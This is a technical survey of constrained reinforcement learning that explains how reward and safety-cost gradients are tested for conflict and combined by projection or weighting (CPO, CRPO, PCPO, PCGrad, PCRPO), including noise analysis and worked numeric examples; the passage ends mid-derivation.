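# Resolving conflicts between reward and safety-cost gradients by projection and blending

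## Constrained reinforcement learning and the conflict between its two gradients

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures damage, danger or rule-breaking, and requires the accumulated cost to stay under a limit. The two aims often conflict, because a change in behaviour that earns more reward tends to raise the cost too. The methods described here handle this conflict within each training update. They compute one direction of change for reward and another for safety, test whether the two conflict, and combine them into one step, usually after removing the part of one that works against the other. The simpler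 alternative is to pursue the two aims in turn.

### The constrained problem

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It assigns to each state $s$ of the surroundings a probability $\pi(a|s)$ for every action $a$. In most of the work discussed here a neural network computes these probabilities, so changing the policy means changing the network's parameters, written $\theta$. At each time step $t$ the agent receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less, and the totals that matter are expectations over many runs:

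$$J_R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of maximising $J_R$ while keeping $J_C \le d$, where the cost limit $d$ is the highest expected accumulated cost a policy may have. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the general form, with several costs and a limit for each, and trace the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. They argue that specifying a reward and some constraints is often more convenient than designing a single reward that produces safe behaviour. When there are few states and their dynamics are known, linear programming can find the best policy directly. This is not possible for a robot with continuously varying joint angles, so training has to improve a policy in many small steps.

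In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) train simulated robots whose reward depends on how fast they run and which incur a cost of 1 for every time step spent above a velocity threshold. If the cost limit is 25 and there is no discounting, the policy may spend an average of 25 steps per run above the threshold. Because the constraint limits only the average, it doesn't forbid any particular action, and one run can have 60 such steps if other runs have few enough.

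While the robot is still learning to stand and shuffle forward, moving faster adds no safety cost. Once it runs near the threshold, almost any change that makes it faster also raises that cost. Gu and colleagues also built a benchmark whose cost takes into account the robot's "health", including whether it falls. In that benchmark, a steadier gait could plausibly increase reward and reduce safety cost at once. Whether reward and safety conflict therefore depends on the task and the stage of training.

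### Policy gradients, natural gradients and trust regions

The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises an expected total fastest. Its formula, which Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, take from work by Richard Sutton and others, is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The second factor is the change in parameters that makes the action more likely, and the first weights it by how well the action turns out. A step along the gradient makes actions with high totals more probable at the expense of the rest. If $Q$ counts costs in place of rewards, the same formula gives the gradient of the expected cost. The agent can estimate both gradients from one batch of experience.

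The natural gradient corrects for an arbitrary choice in that definition, which is how to measure the length of a step. The "fastest" direction gives the largest improvement for a step of a given length, but ordinary length in parameter space is a poor measure of how much the policy changes. A small change to one weight can alter the policy far more than a large change to another. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, proposed measuring steps by the structure of the policy instead. The natural gradient is $F^{-1}\nabla J$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each combination of parameters affects the action probabilities. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) shows that both gradients solve the problem of maximising $\nabla J\cdot\Delta$ over steps $\Delta$ of bounded size. Bounding $\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2$ gives the ordinary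 gradient, and bounding $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$ gives the natural one.

A trust region is a bound on how far one update may move the policy, usually in KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Updates are bounded because a gradient describes the objective only near the current policy, and a neural network policy can collapse after a single bad update. Schulman and colleagues' algorithm, TRPO, maximises a local estimate of the reward while holding the average KL divergence between old and new policy below a number $\delta$, which they set at 0.01. In their locomotion experiments, TRPO produced hopping and walking gaits that moved forward, while the plain natural gradient with a tuned, fixed step coefficient produced neither. Achiam and colleagues added the cost constraint to this update, calling the result CPO, and proved that the new policy's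 cost exceeds the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $\epsilon_C$ is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state, where cost advantage measures how much more costly its choice of action is expected to be than the old policy's. This bound is loose, since with $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front of $\epsilon_C$ is about 1,400. In practice, keeping costs near the limit depends much more on the accuracy of the local estimates than on the theorem.

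### When the two gradients conflict

Papers in this area differ in the signs they use, and the difference is easy to trip over. Here $g_r=\nabla J_R$ is the reward gradient and $g_s=-\nabla J_C$ is the safety gradient, so that $g_s$ points towards lower cost and both vectors point the way one would like to go. The gradients conflict when

$$g_r\cdot g_s<0,$$

which means that the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. To first order, a step of size $\alpha$ along $g_r$ changes the expected cost by $-\alpha\, g_r\cdot g_s$. Under conflict that is an increase. By the same arithmetic, a small step along $g_s$ loses reward. Gu and colleagues write $g_c$ for what is here $g_s$. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with gradients that point towards higher cost, and with that sign a reward gradient and a cost gradient conflict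 when their inner product is positive.

When the reward and safety gradients conflict, following either one alone harms the other objective, but another direction may still improve both. For example, let $g_r=(2,1)$ and $g_s=(-1,1)$. Their inner product is $-1$ and the angle between them is about 108 degrees, so they conflict. A step of size 0.1 along $g_r$ raises reward by 0.5 but also raises cost by 0.1. A small step along the sum $g_r+g_s=(1,2)$ raises reward and lowers cost, because the sum has a positive inner product with both gradients.

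### Multipliers and switching

The most common treatment of a CMDP folds the constraint into the objective. It introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, the weight on cost, and considers

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)-d\big).$$

Training alternates between two updates. The policy moves along $g_r+\lambda g_s$, and then $\lambda$ changes in proportion to $J_C-d$, rising while the cost is over the limit and falling while it is under, but never below zero. The policy update is already a blend of the two gradients, but its weight $\lambda$ depends on the history of the cost, not on the angle between the gradients.

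Xu and colleagues object that the multiplier reacts late. Suppose $\lambda$ has grown to 2 during a spell of violations, the cost has since dropped to 5 below the limit, and the multiplier's learning rate is 0.01. Each update then lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05, so the multiplier continues to penalize the policy for another forty updates, even though the policy already satisfies the constraint. A higher learning rate shortens the delay but can make the multiplier overshoot. Results also depend on the multiplier's starting value, and tuning the two settings takes a lot of computation.

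Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), from Xu and colleagues, uses no multiplier. Each iteration updates the policy for either reward alone or cost alone, depending on the current cost.

1. Estimate $Q$ for the reward and for every cost under the current policy.
2. From these, estimate the expected accumulated cost $J_{C_i}$ for each constraint $i$.
3. If every estimate is at most $d_i+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small tolerance, store the current parameters in a list and take one step to raise reward.
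4. Otherwise pick any one cost that exceeds $d_i+\eta$ and take one step to lower it, ignoring reward.

After $T$ iterations the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the stored list. Any standard policy optimiser, such as TRPO, can compute the steps. For policies that store a separate parameter for each state and action and are updated by natural gradients, Xu and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and the excess over the cost limit both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The result holds with high probability from any starting policy, safe or not, but it applies only to the randomly drawn policy and does not cover deploying the last one. The proof extends to policies computed by a two-layer neural network, with an additional error that shrinks as the network widens. In that setting the excess cost still falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, compared with a known rate of $1/T^{1/4}$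 for a multiplier method.

### The complaint against switching

Gu and colleagues' work on combining the gradients starts from an objection to CRPO. Because CRPO corrects the cost only after a violation, it can oscillate near the limit. A reward step pushes the cost over, a safety step brings it back but gives up reward, and the next reward step pushes it over again. When the constraint matters, the best permitted policy tends to sit right on the limit, so training may spend most of its later stages near it.

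Alternating between reward and safety steps undoes part of the progress, but not all of it. In the example above, the reward step raises reward by 0.5 and cost by 0.1. A safety step of the same size, 0.1 along $g_s$, then lowers cost by 0.2 and reward by 0.1. Together, the two steps raise reward by 0.4 and lower cost by 0.1, exactly as one step along $g_r+g_s$ would. To first order, then, taking one step each way is the same as adding the gradients.

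The waste grows with the angle between the two gradients. If the two steps have equal length, as they roughly do when a trust region fixes their size, together they keep a fraction $1+\cos\phi$ of the reward step's gain, where $\phi$ is the angle as the trust region measures it. That fraction is half at 120 degrees and about 1.5 per cent at 170 degrees, where two updates' worth of experience produces almost no gain in reward. Large steps and noisy estimates can waste more than this calculation suggests, since a cost estimate that fluctuates around the limit causes extra switches between reward and cost steps.

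The experiments in the CRPO paper suggest a milder problem. Xu and colleagues trained agents on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a two-link arm, each with two costs. CRPO's cost curves settled almost exactly at their limits, while those of the multiplier method used for comparison moved above and below them. The curves average ten training runs, which would smooth out any step-by-step alternation. They show that switching can hold a cost near its limit on simple tasks, but not whether it uses more experience than necessary.

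### Where the idea of combining gradients came from

The rules for combining gradients come mostly from multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once. In 2012 Jean-Antoine Désidéri published the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which finds a direction that improves every objective or stops where the conditions for a joint optimum hold. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) applied it to neural networks. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCGrad, a rule that needs less computation and removes from each task's gradient the part that opposes another's. Yao and colleagues applied the multi-objective view to safe reinforcement learning with several costs in GradS (2023), and Gu and colleagues applied projection to the reward and cost gradients in PCRPO (2024). Achiam and colleagues mention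 that Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya had already used gradient projection to enforce constraints in 2007, but fault the approach because it cannot keep a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place.

Reasoning about gradient conflict from multi-task learning needs checking before it is applied to constrained reinforcement learning. In multi-task learning, every task's loss is worth lowering further, whereas a cost already under its limit needs no more reduction, and protecting it from every small increase may sacrifice reward without any benefit. Yu and colleagues also hypothesized that conflict does damage when one gradient is much larger than the other and the objective curves sharply, not that it is harmful by itself.

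### Projecting a gradient and projecting a policy

"Projection" refers to two different operations. PCGrad and its descendants project gradients, subtracting from one gradient its component along another before updating the policy. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) projects the policy itself. Its algorithm, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step for reward, which may produce a policy that violates the constraint. It then replaces that policy with the nearest one that satisfies a linear estimate of the constraint, measured by either KL divergence or Euclidean distance between parameters.

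The two operations are close relatives, as the formula for PCPO's update reveals. With ordinary distance used throughout, and $b=J_C-d$ for the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit, the change in parameters is

$$\Delta=\alpha g_r+\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{b-\alpha\, g_r\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\right)g_s.$$

When the cost sits exactly at the limit, $b$ is zero. If the gradients conflict, the second term then cancels the component of the reward step that opposes $g_s$, and projecting the policy gives the same update as projecting the reward gradient. Away from the limit they part company. For the example gradients and a step size of 0.1 the parameter changes are these:

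| Current cost | Projecting the reward gradient | Projecting the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 under the limit | (0.15, 0.15) | (0.20, 0.10) |
| At the limit | (0.15, 0.15) | (0.15, 0.15) |
| 0.3 over the limit | (0.15, 0.15) | (0.00, 0.30) |

Projecting the reward gradient depends only on the angle between the gradients, and it keeps the cost at its current level to first order, even if that level is over the limit. Projecting the policy instead depends on how far the cost is from the limit. If the cost is far enough below the limit, the projection leaves the reward step unchanged, even when the gradients conflict. If the cost is over the limit, it adds enough of $g_s$ to bring the estimated cost back. It can do this even when the gradients agree, if the reward step alone would not reduce the cost enough. A method built on gradient projection therefore needs an additional rule based on the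 cost itself.

According to *CSPO* (2026), a later paper on constrained policy updates, the drawback of PCPO's simplicity is "enforcing feasibility only after the reward step". CPO considers reward and constraint together in one problem, but Yang and colleagues point out that this problem may have no solution when the current policy is already over the limit. PCPO's second stage was meant to recover from this situation. On two simulated robot tasks and two traffic-control tasks, Yang and colleagues report that PCPO had about 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and around 15 per cent more reward.

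## Estimating the two gradients and testing whether they conflict

A method that responds to gradient conflict must first estimate $g_r$ and $g_s$, usually from a few thousand steps of experience. It then tests for conflict by computing their inner product. The result depends on how the method measures angles and on how much of each estimated gradient is noise.

### From rollouts to an inner product

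Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give pseudocode for the estimates. Their algorithm builds on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a simpler relative of TRPO. In outline the procedure is:

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record the states, actions, rewards and costs. These records are called rollouts.
2. Maintain two value functions, or critics: networks that predict the future reward and the future cost from a given state.
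3. For every recorded action, compute a reward advantage and a cost advantage, meaning how much more reward or cost the action brought than the critic expected from that state.
4. Form two surrogate objectives. Each averages, over the recorded actions, the advantage times the ratio of the new policy's probability for that action to the old policy's.
5. Differentiate both with respect to the policy's parameters, and reverse the sign of the cost gradient to get $g_s$.
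6. Take the inner product $g_r\cdot g_s$, or divide it by the two lengths to get the cosine of the angle.

The advantage replaces $Q$ in the policy gradient formula. Subtracting the critic's prediction removes much of the noise without changing the expected gradient, because the prediction depends only on the state. Fan and colleagues compute both advantages by generalized advantage estimation, which mixes short-range estimates that rely more on the critic with long-range ones that rely more on the recorded outcomes, so a poor critic can bias the gradient.

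PPO also clips each surrogate, so an action stops contributing to a surrogate's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction that improves that surrogate. An action can have a good reward advantage and a bad cost advantage, so clipping may drop it from one gradient and keep it in the other. The best time to test for conflict is before the first step on a new batch, when all the probability ratios equal 1 and both gradients use the whole batch.

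A positive product means conflict in both Fan and colleagues' pseudocode and Yao and colleagues' work. Fan and colleagues' algorithm removes the shared component whatever the product's sign, whereas Gu and colleagues' projection method, PCRPO, projects only when the angle between the gradients exceeds 90 degrees.

### Choosing how to measure the angle

Normalising the gradients to unit length cannot change the sign of their inner product, but it does affect the size of the update, because the longer gradient would otherwise dominate a blend. The risk is that a cost gradient that is almost zero, and mostly noise, gets the same length as a well-estimated reward gradient.

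The choice of metric can change the sign of the inner product between the two gradients. Suppose the optimiser multiplies the gradient by a positive definite matrix $P$ before taking a step, where $P$ is the identity for plain gradient ascent and $F^{-1}$ for the natural gradient. A reward step $\alpha P g_r$ then changes the expected cost, to first order, by $-\alpha\, g_s^{\top}P g_r$. To predict whether the step will raise cost, the test should therefore use the sign of $g_s^{\top}P g_r$, with the same $P$ as the update. A TRPO-style method already computes $F^{-1}g_r$, so the test adds only an inner product with $g_s$.

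The example gradients $g_r=(2,1)$ and $g_s=(-1,1)$ show the difference. Here $\mathrm{diag}(a,b)$ is a diagonal Fisher matrix with diagonal entries $a$ and $b$.

| Fisher matrix $F$ | Plain product $g_r\cdot g_s$ | Fisher metric $g_r^{\top}F^{-1}g_s$ | Plain product of the two natural gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| diag(1.5, 1) | −1 | −0.33 | +0.11 |
| diag(4, 1) | −1 | +0.50 | +0.88 |

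In the bottom row, the policy is four times as sensitive to the first parameter as to the second, so the natural gradient step is shorter in the first parameter and points along $(0.5, 1)$. This step lowers cost, whereas a step along the ordinary reward gradient would raise it.

The last column corresponds to the test that *KFCPO* (Lim and Yoo, 2025) applies to every minibatch. KFCPO computes natural gradients with K-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of the Fisher matrix that takes little compute to invert, then uses the ordinary cosine to compare them. In the middle row this test shows no conflict, even though a natural-gradient step for reward would raise the cost. PCRPO's projection formulas also use the ordinary inner product, although Gu and colleagues apply them to natural gradients. KFCPO also keeps separate Fisher estimates for reward and cost. By Lim and Yoo's own definition, the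 Fisher matrix depends only on the policy, so both estimate the same thing and any difference between them is estimation error.

A third option is to compare gradients over actions instead of parameters. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, which shifts the policy's average action during data collection. For a Gaussian policy with covariance $\Sigma$, the shift is proportional to $\Sigma g$, where $g$ is a gradient with respect to the action, so COX-Q measures conflict by $g_i^{\top}\Sigma g_j$. The arithmetic is the same as before, with $\Sigma$ in place of $F^{-1}$. If the example vectors were action gradients and the two action variances were 0.25 and 1, the product would be +0.5. COX-Q applies the test only where the estimated cost exceeds the limit, and it checks whether the combined direction $g_r+\lambda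 g_s$ would harm either objective.

This test checks for conflict in only one state. A parameter gradient averages over all the states in a batch, and changing a shared network for one state changes its behaviour in others. Reward and cost can therefore conflict in parameter space while agreeing over actions in most states, or the reverse. The action metric is suited to exploration and a parameter metric to the policy update.

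### How noise shrinks the cosine

Let each estimate be $\hat g=g+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero and is typically $n$ times as long as the true gradient $g$. If the noise in the two estimates is independent, the expected inner product is still $g_r\cdot g_s$, but both measured lengths grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+n^2}$. The measured cosine is therefore roughly

$$\cos(\hat g_r,\hat g_s)\approx\frac{\cos(g_r,g_s)}{1+n^2}.$$

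With $n=3$, the estimated cosine is about −0.08 when the true cosine is −0.8, so two sharply opposed gradients look almost perpendicular. The approximation works when the squared length of the estimate varies little from batch to batch. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) places the same condition on its model of the cosine between one noisy gradient and the true gradient.

This shrinkage doesn't change the sign of the average cosine, but random variation can flip the sign measured in a single batch. If the noise were spread evenly over the roughly 8,000 parameters of a small policy network, the measured cosine would vary by only about 0.01 between batches, and a value of −0.08 would be clearly negative. If the noise lay mostly in 50 directions, the cosine would vary by about 0.14, and its sign would be wrong in more than a quarter of batches. In either case, a rule that acts only when the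 cosine is below a fixed threshold, such as −0.2, would rarely act.

Noise also weakens the projection. Projection subtracts a multiple of $\hat g_s$ from $\hat g_r$, and the coefficient, $\hat g_r\cdot\hat g_s/\|\hat g_s\|^2$, shrinks by the same factor $1+n^2$. With $n=3$, the projected update still raises cost by about nine-tenths as much, on average, as the unprojected one. The problem can't be detected from the update, because the projected reward gradient is exactly perpendicular to $\hat g_s$.

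Several published measures are versions of $n$. The pooled signal-to-noise ratio in *Drowning in Routine* (2026) is $1/n$. The gradient noise scale, which *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) uses to choose batch sizes, is $n^2$ times the batch size. Cutting $n$ from 3 to 1 therefore takes nine times as much data. One can also find $n$ by estimating the same gradient repeatedly from fresh rollouts, since two independent estimates have an expected cosine of about $1/(1+n^2)$. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) compared repeated estimates this way across sample sizes and reported that about 2,000 state-action pairs were typical in practice.

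The noise level changes during training. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated $n^2$ exactly for some simple control systems with Gaussian policies. It typically rose as the policy approached an optimum, and sometimes it blew up. Their setting has one objective, whose gradient vanishes at the optimum. The rise may be milder at a constrained optimum, where the reward gradient usually doesn't vanish because the safety gradient balances it. Still, a batch size that was adequate early in training may be too small near the cost limit.

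### When both estimates use the same rollouts

The calculation so far assumed independent noise, but nearly every method estimates both gradients from the same rollouts. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two noise vectors. The measured cosine becomes approximately

$$\frac{\cos(g_r,g_s)+\rho n^2}{1+n^2}.$$

With $n=3$, the noise term has nine times the weight of the true cosine. If the two gradients are perpendicular and $\rho=-0.5$, the measured cosine is −0.45, which looks like a serious conflict. If the true cosine is −0.8 and $\rho=0.2$, the measured cosine is +0.1, so a serious conflict would be missed.

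Such correlations arise easily. For example, a walking robot may fall early in some runs by chance. Those runs collect less reward and less cost, so their actions look bad for reward and good for safety, which pushes the two gradient estimates in opposite directions. The measured conflict is then partly due to chance in a few runs.

To remove this bias, we can split the rollouts into two halves, estimate both gradients on each half, and multiply the reward gradient from one half by the safety gradient from the other. The noise in the two factors is independent as long as the split keeps whole rollouts together. Each half holds less data, so $n^2$ doubles and any single estimate is less certain. Averaging the split-half products over many updates gives a much better estimate of how often and how strongly the objectives conflict, but it doesn't determine what the algorithm should do in the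 current update.

### Weights that depend on the noise

A noisy conflict test causes a further problem when the algorithm uses its result to combine the same noisy gradients. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond* that this can prevent convergence. The combined update is $\sum_i\lambda_i\hat g_i$, and in PCGrad, MGDA and a related method, CAGrad, the weights $\lambda_i$ depend on the sampled gradients $\hat g_i$. Each sampled gradient may be correct on average, but the average of $\lambda_i\hat g_i$ differs from the average of $\lambda_i$ times the average of $\hat g_i$ whenever the two are correlated.

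Their counterexample minimises two losses over points $(x,y)$ with $-1\le x\le 1$ and $y\ge 0$. Each sample of the first loss is either $(x+1)^2+(y-2)^2$ or $(x+5)^2+(y+2)^2$, with equal probability. The second loss is the first with $x$ replaced by $-x$. On average, both losses fall as $y$ falls, so the best trade-offs lie on the line $y=0$.

By hand calculation, PCGrad's update at the point $(0, 0.4)$ moves $y$ down by 1.57 per unit of step size when it uses the true gradients. With gradients sampled independently for the two losses, there are four equally likely cases, and the average update moves $y$ up by 0.09, which increases both losses. In half of the cases, one sampled gradient is short and the other is long. PCGrad then gives the short one a weight of 1.74 and the long one only 0.64, and in this problem the short samples push $y$ the wrong way. Fixed equal weights would move $y$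 down by 0.8 on average. Zhou and colleagues built the example to make the failure visible, but they also found non-convergence with ordinary Gaussian noise.

Their correction averages the weights over time. At update $k$ the algorithm computes weights $\hat\lambda_k$ by its usual rule, and then uses

$$\lambda_k=\alpha_k\lambda_{k-1}+(1-\alpha_k)\hat\lambda_k.$$

The averaged weights vary less from batch to batch, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks as this variance does. They start $\alpha_k$ at 0 and let it approach 1, so the method begins as ordinary PCGrad or MGDA and ends close to a blend with fixed weights. With suitable settings, the method converges at the usual rate for a single objective.

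In a test on classifying two overlapping digits, averaging the weights helped more as batches shrank. At a batch size of 8, MGDA's final loss on the left digit was 0.44 without averaging and 0.24 with it. At a batch size of 2, the losses were 0.71 and 0.28. On a street-scene task, PCGrad gained less from averaging than MGDA did. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be because PCGrad leaves non-conflicting gradients unchanged. Both tasks are supervised learning, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is in safe reinforcement learning.

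In the constrained setting, averaging makes the weights respond late, much as a Lagrange multiplier does, so an update with old weights may conflict with one of the current gradients. The convergence result doesn't help to meet the limit $d$, because it concerns Pareto stationary points, which can have any cost.

Gu and colleagues cite the problem but use a different remedy for PCRPO: they fit the $Q$ functions for long enough that the variance of the natural gradient estimate approaches zero. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) presents longer fitting and averaged weights as alternatives. Longer fitting is a sound remedy when the policy has a separate parameter for each state and action, because the natural gradient update then depends directly on $Q$. With a neural network policy, the gradient is also an average over a limited sample of states and actions, which adds noise that a better critic does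 not remove.

Later work in multi-objective optimisation used other corrections. MoCo, from *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022), keeps a running average of each gradient and computes the weights from those averages. MoDo, from *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023), uses independent samples so that noise in the weights is unrelated to noise in the gradients. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the proofs for averaged weights and for MoCo assume bounded objective values; MoDo's analysis relaxes that assumption.

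A fourth approach keeps the rule unchanged and increases the batch size at every update. In *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, Chen (2026) proved a much faster convergence rate for this approach than was previously known, using a proof strategy that ChatGPT generated. The table gives the rates that Chen lists for the squared distance from Pareto stationarity, measured by the length of the MGDA direction, without logarithmic factors. The last column converts them from the number of updates $T$ to the number of samples $N$.

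| Correction | Rate in updates | Rate in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights (Zhou and colleagues) | $T^{-1/4}$ | $N^{-1/4}$ |
| Averaged gradients (MoCo) | $T^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Independent samples (MoDo) | $T^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Linearly growing batches (Chen) | $T^{-1}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |

Growing batches lose their advantage in the last column because $T$ updates use a number of samples proportional to $T^2$. In reinforcement learning, every sample requires new experience, and the MoCo paper warns that collecting ever more rollouts per update may be infeasible. For a robot or a slow simulator, averaged gradients or independent samples seem more practical, though the older gradients in an average become outdated as the policy changes.

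### Sparse costs

In many safety tasks the cost is zero except at rare events such as collisions. If one run in 200 includes a collision and a batch contains 20 runs, about nine batches in ten contain no collision. The estimated safety gradient in those batches is close to zero if the critic is accurate; otherwise it consists mainly of the critic's errors, which normalisation then magnifies. Li and colleagues caution that cost estimates are especially unreliable early in training. Fan and colleagues assume in their convergence theory that the cost gradient's length never falls below some positive number, but a batch without costs breaks that assumption in practice. It is safer to treat such a batch as inconclusive than to count it as evidence that the gradients agree.

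*Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses the angle test to decide how much data to collect next. Its algorithm, ESPO, enlarges the next batch when it finds a conflict near the cost limit and shrinks it otherwise. Collecting more data when the objectives compete is sensible, but the angle is only an indirect guide to how much data the gradient estimates need. For example, a batch with no collisions may show no conflict and so lead to a smaller next batch, when a larger one would be more useful. Estimating the noise in the gradients is a more direct way to judge how much data is needed.

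### What to log during training

A conflict rate on its own is hard to interpret. These quantities make it possible to tell a real conflict from a noisy reading:

- the inner product and cosine in the metric of the actual update, along with the raw lengths of both gradients
- the same inner product from split halves of the batch, averaged over many updates
- the number of runs with any cost, and the current cost relative to the limit
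- the noise level $n$ for each gradient
- the weights that the method gave to the two gradients, and whether it projected

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* gives a way to calculate the noise level from a single batch. Divide the $B$ samples into $m$ micro-batches of $b$ samples each, compute a gradient $g_i$ on each, and let $\bar g$ be their mean. Then

$$N=\frac{b}{m-1}\sum_i\|g_i-\bar g\|^2,\qquad S=\|\bar g\|^2-\frac{N}{B},\qquad n^2=\frac{N}{BS}.$$

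Here $N$ estimates the noise of a single sample, and $S$ estimates the squared length of the true gradient. If $\|\bar g\|^2=10$ and $N/B=9$, then $S=1$ and $n=3$. As with the split halves, a micro-batch should contain whole rollouts, because steps within one rollout are not independent. When noise dominates, $S$ can be negative, so it helps to average $N$ and $S$ over many updates before dividing. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) similarly smooths the measured gradient lengths before estimating a critic's noise scale.

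## Computing an update that raises reward without raising cost

A method that has found a conflict must choose a single direction for the update. All the rules in this section produce a weighted sum of the two gradients, so apart from its length the update has the form

$$d=g_r+\lambda g_s,\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Unlike the Lagrange multiplier method, most of these rules compute $\lambda$ from the current gradients alone.

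The example throughout is $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-4,3)$. Their inner product is −4, the angle between them is about 143 degrees, and the safety gradient is five times as long as the reward gradient. The difference in length matters because the rules barely differ when the gradients are equally long.

### Which weights improve both objectives

To first order, a small step $\alpha$ along $d$ raises reward by $\alpha\,g_r\cdot d$ and lowers cost by $\alpha\,g_s\cdot d$. In the example,

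$$g_r\cdot d=1-4\lambda,\qquad g_s\cdot d=25\lambda-4.$$

Both are positive only if $\lambda$ lies between 0.16 and 0.25. With a smaller weight the cost rises, and with a larger one the reward falls. In general, writing $k$ for $|\cos\phi|$, the range is

$$k\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_s\|}<\lambda<\frac{1}{k}\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_s\|}.$$

The upper end of the range is $1/k^2$ times the lower end. That factor is 33 at an angle of 100 degrees, 1.6 at 143 degrees and 1.03 at 170 degrees. A rough choice of weight is therefore good enough when the conflict is mild, but the choice must be nearly exact when the conflict is strong. If the gradients are exactly opposed, no weight improves both objectives.

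The plain average of the example gradients is $(-1.5,1.5)$, which corresponds to $\lambda=1$. It lowers reward because the long safety gradient dominates the sum. The general formula shows that the plain average harms one objective only if the shorter gradient is less than $k$ times as long as the other. At a cosine of −0.2, one gradient would have to be more than five times as long as the other, so mild conflict between gradients of similar length needs no special treatment.

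### Projecting both gradients

PCGrad handles two gradients as follows, in the algorithm that Yu and colleagues give:

1. Compute the inner product. If it is not negative, add the gradients unchanged.
2. Otherwise, remove from $g_r$ its component along $g_s$.
3. Remove from $g_s$ its component along the original $g_r$, not the version that step 2 produced.
4. Add the two results.

In symbols, the projected gradients are

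$$g_r^+=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s,\qquad g_s^+=g_s-\frac{g_r\cdot g_s}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

In the example, $g_r^+=(0.36,0.48)$ and $g_s^+=(0,3)$. PCGrad's update is their sum, $(0.36,3.48)$. PCRPO, from Gu and colleagues, uses half that sum, $(0.18,1.74)$, when its weights are equal. Per unit of step size, the halved update raises reward by 0.18 and lowers cost by 4.5.

The improvement in both objectives is not an accident of the example. Since $g_s^+$ is perpendicular to $g_r$, it has no first-order effect on reward, and therefore

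$$g_r\cdot\frac{g_r^++g_s^+}{2}=\tfrac12\,g_r\cdot g_r^+=\tfrac12\,\|g_r\|^2(1-\cos^2\phi).$$

Swapping the two gradients gives the reduction in cost, $\tfrac12\|g_s\|^2(1-\cos^2\phi)$. When the gradients conflict, the increase in reward and the reduction in cost are both positive unless the gradients are exactly opposed, which makes both projections, and therefore the update, zero.

The same argument covers unequal weights. In the example, an update $\beta_r g_r^++\beta_s g_s^+$ raises reward at a rate of $0.36\,\beta_r$ and lowers cost at a rate of $9\,\beta_s$. Each weight affects only one objective, so no pair of positive weights can harm either. This makes the weights easier to choose than those on unprojected gradients, which have to fall within the narrow range above.

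As with the conflict test, the projection must use the same metric as the step, or the proof fails. Suppose that $(1,0)$ and $(-4,3)$ are natural gradients, and that the Fisher matrix $F$ has ones on its diagonal and −0.5 off it. A step along $d$ then changes reward at the rate $(1,0)\,F\,d$. For the projected update $d=(0.18,1.74)$, this rate is $0.18-0.87=-0.69$, so the update lowers reward. With the Fisher inner product in the projection formulas, the rate would be about +0.09. PCRPO uses the ordinary inner product, so this error can occur.

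### Gradients of equal length

If $\|g_r\|=\|g_s\|$, both projection coefficients equal $\cos\phi$, and the sum simplifies:

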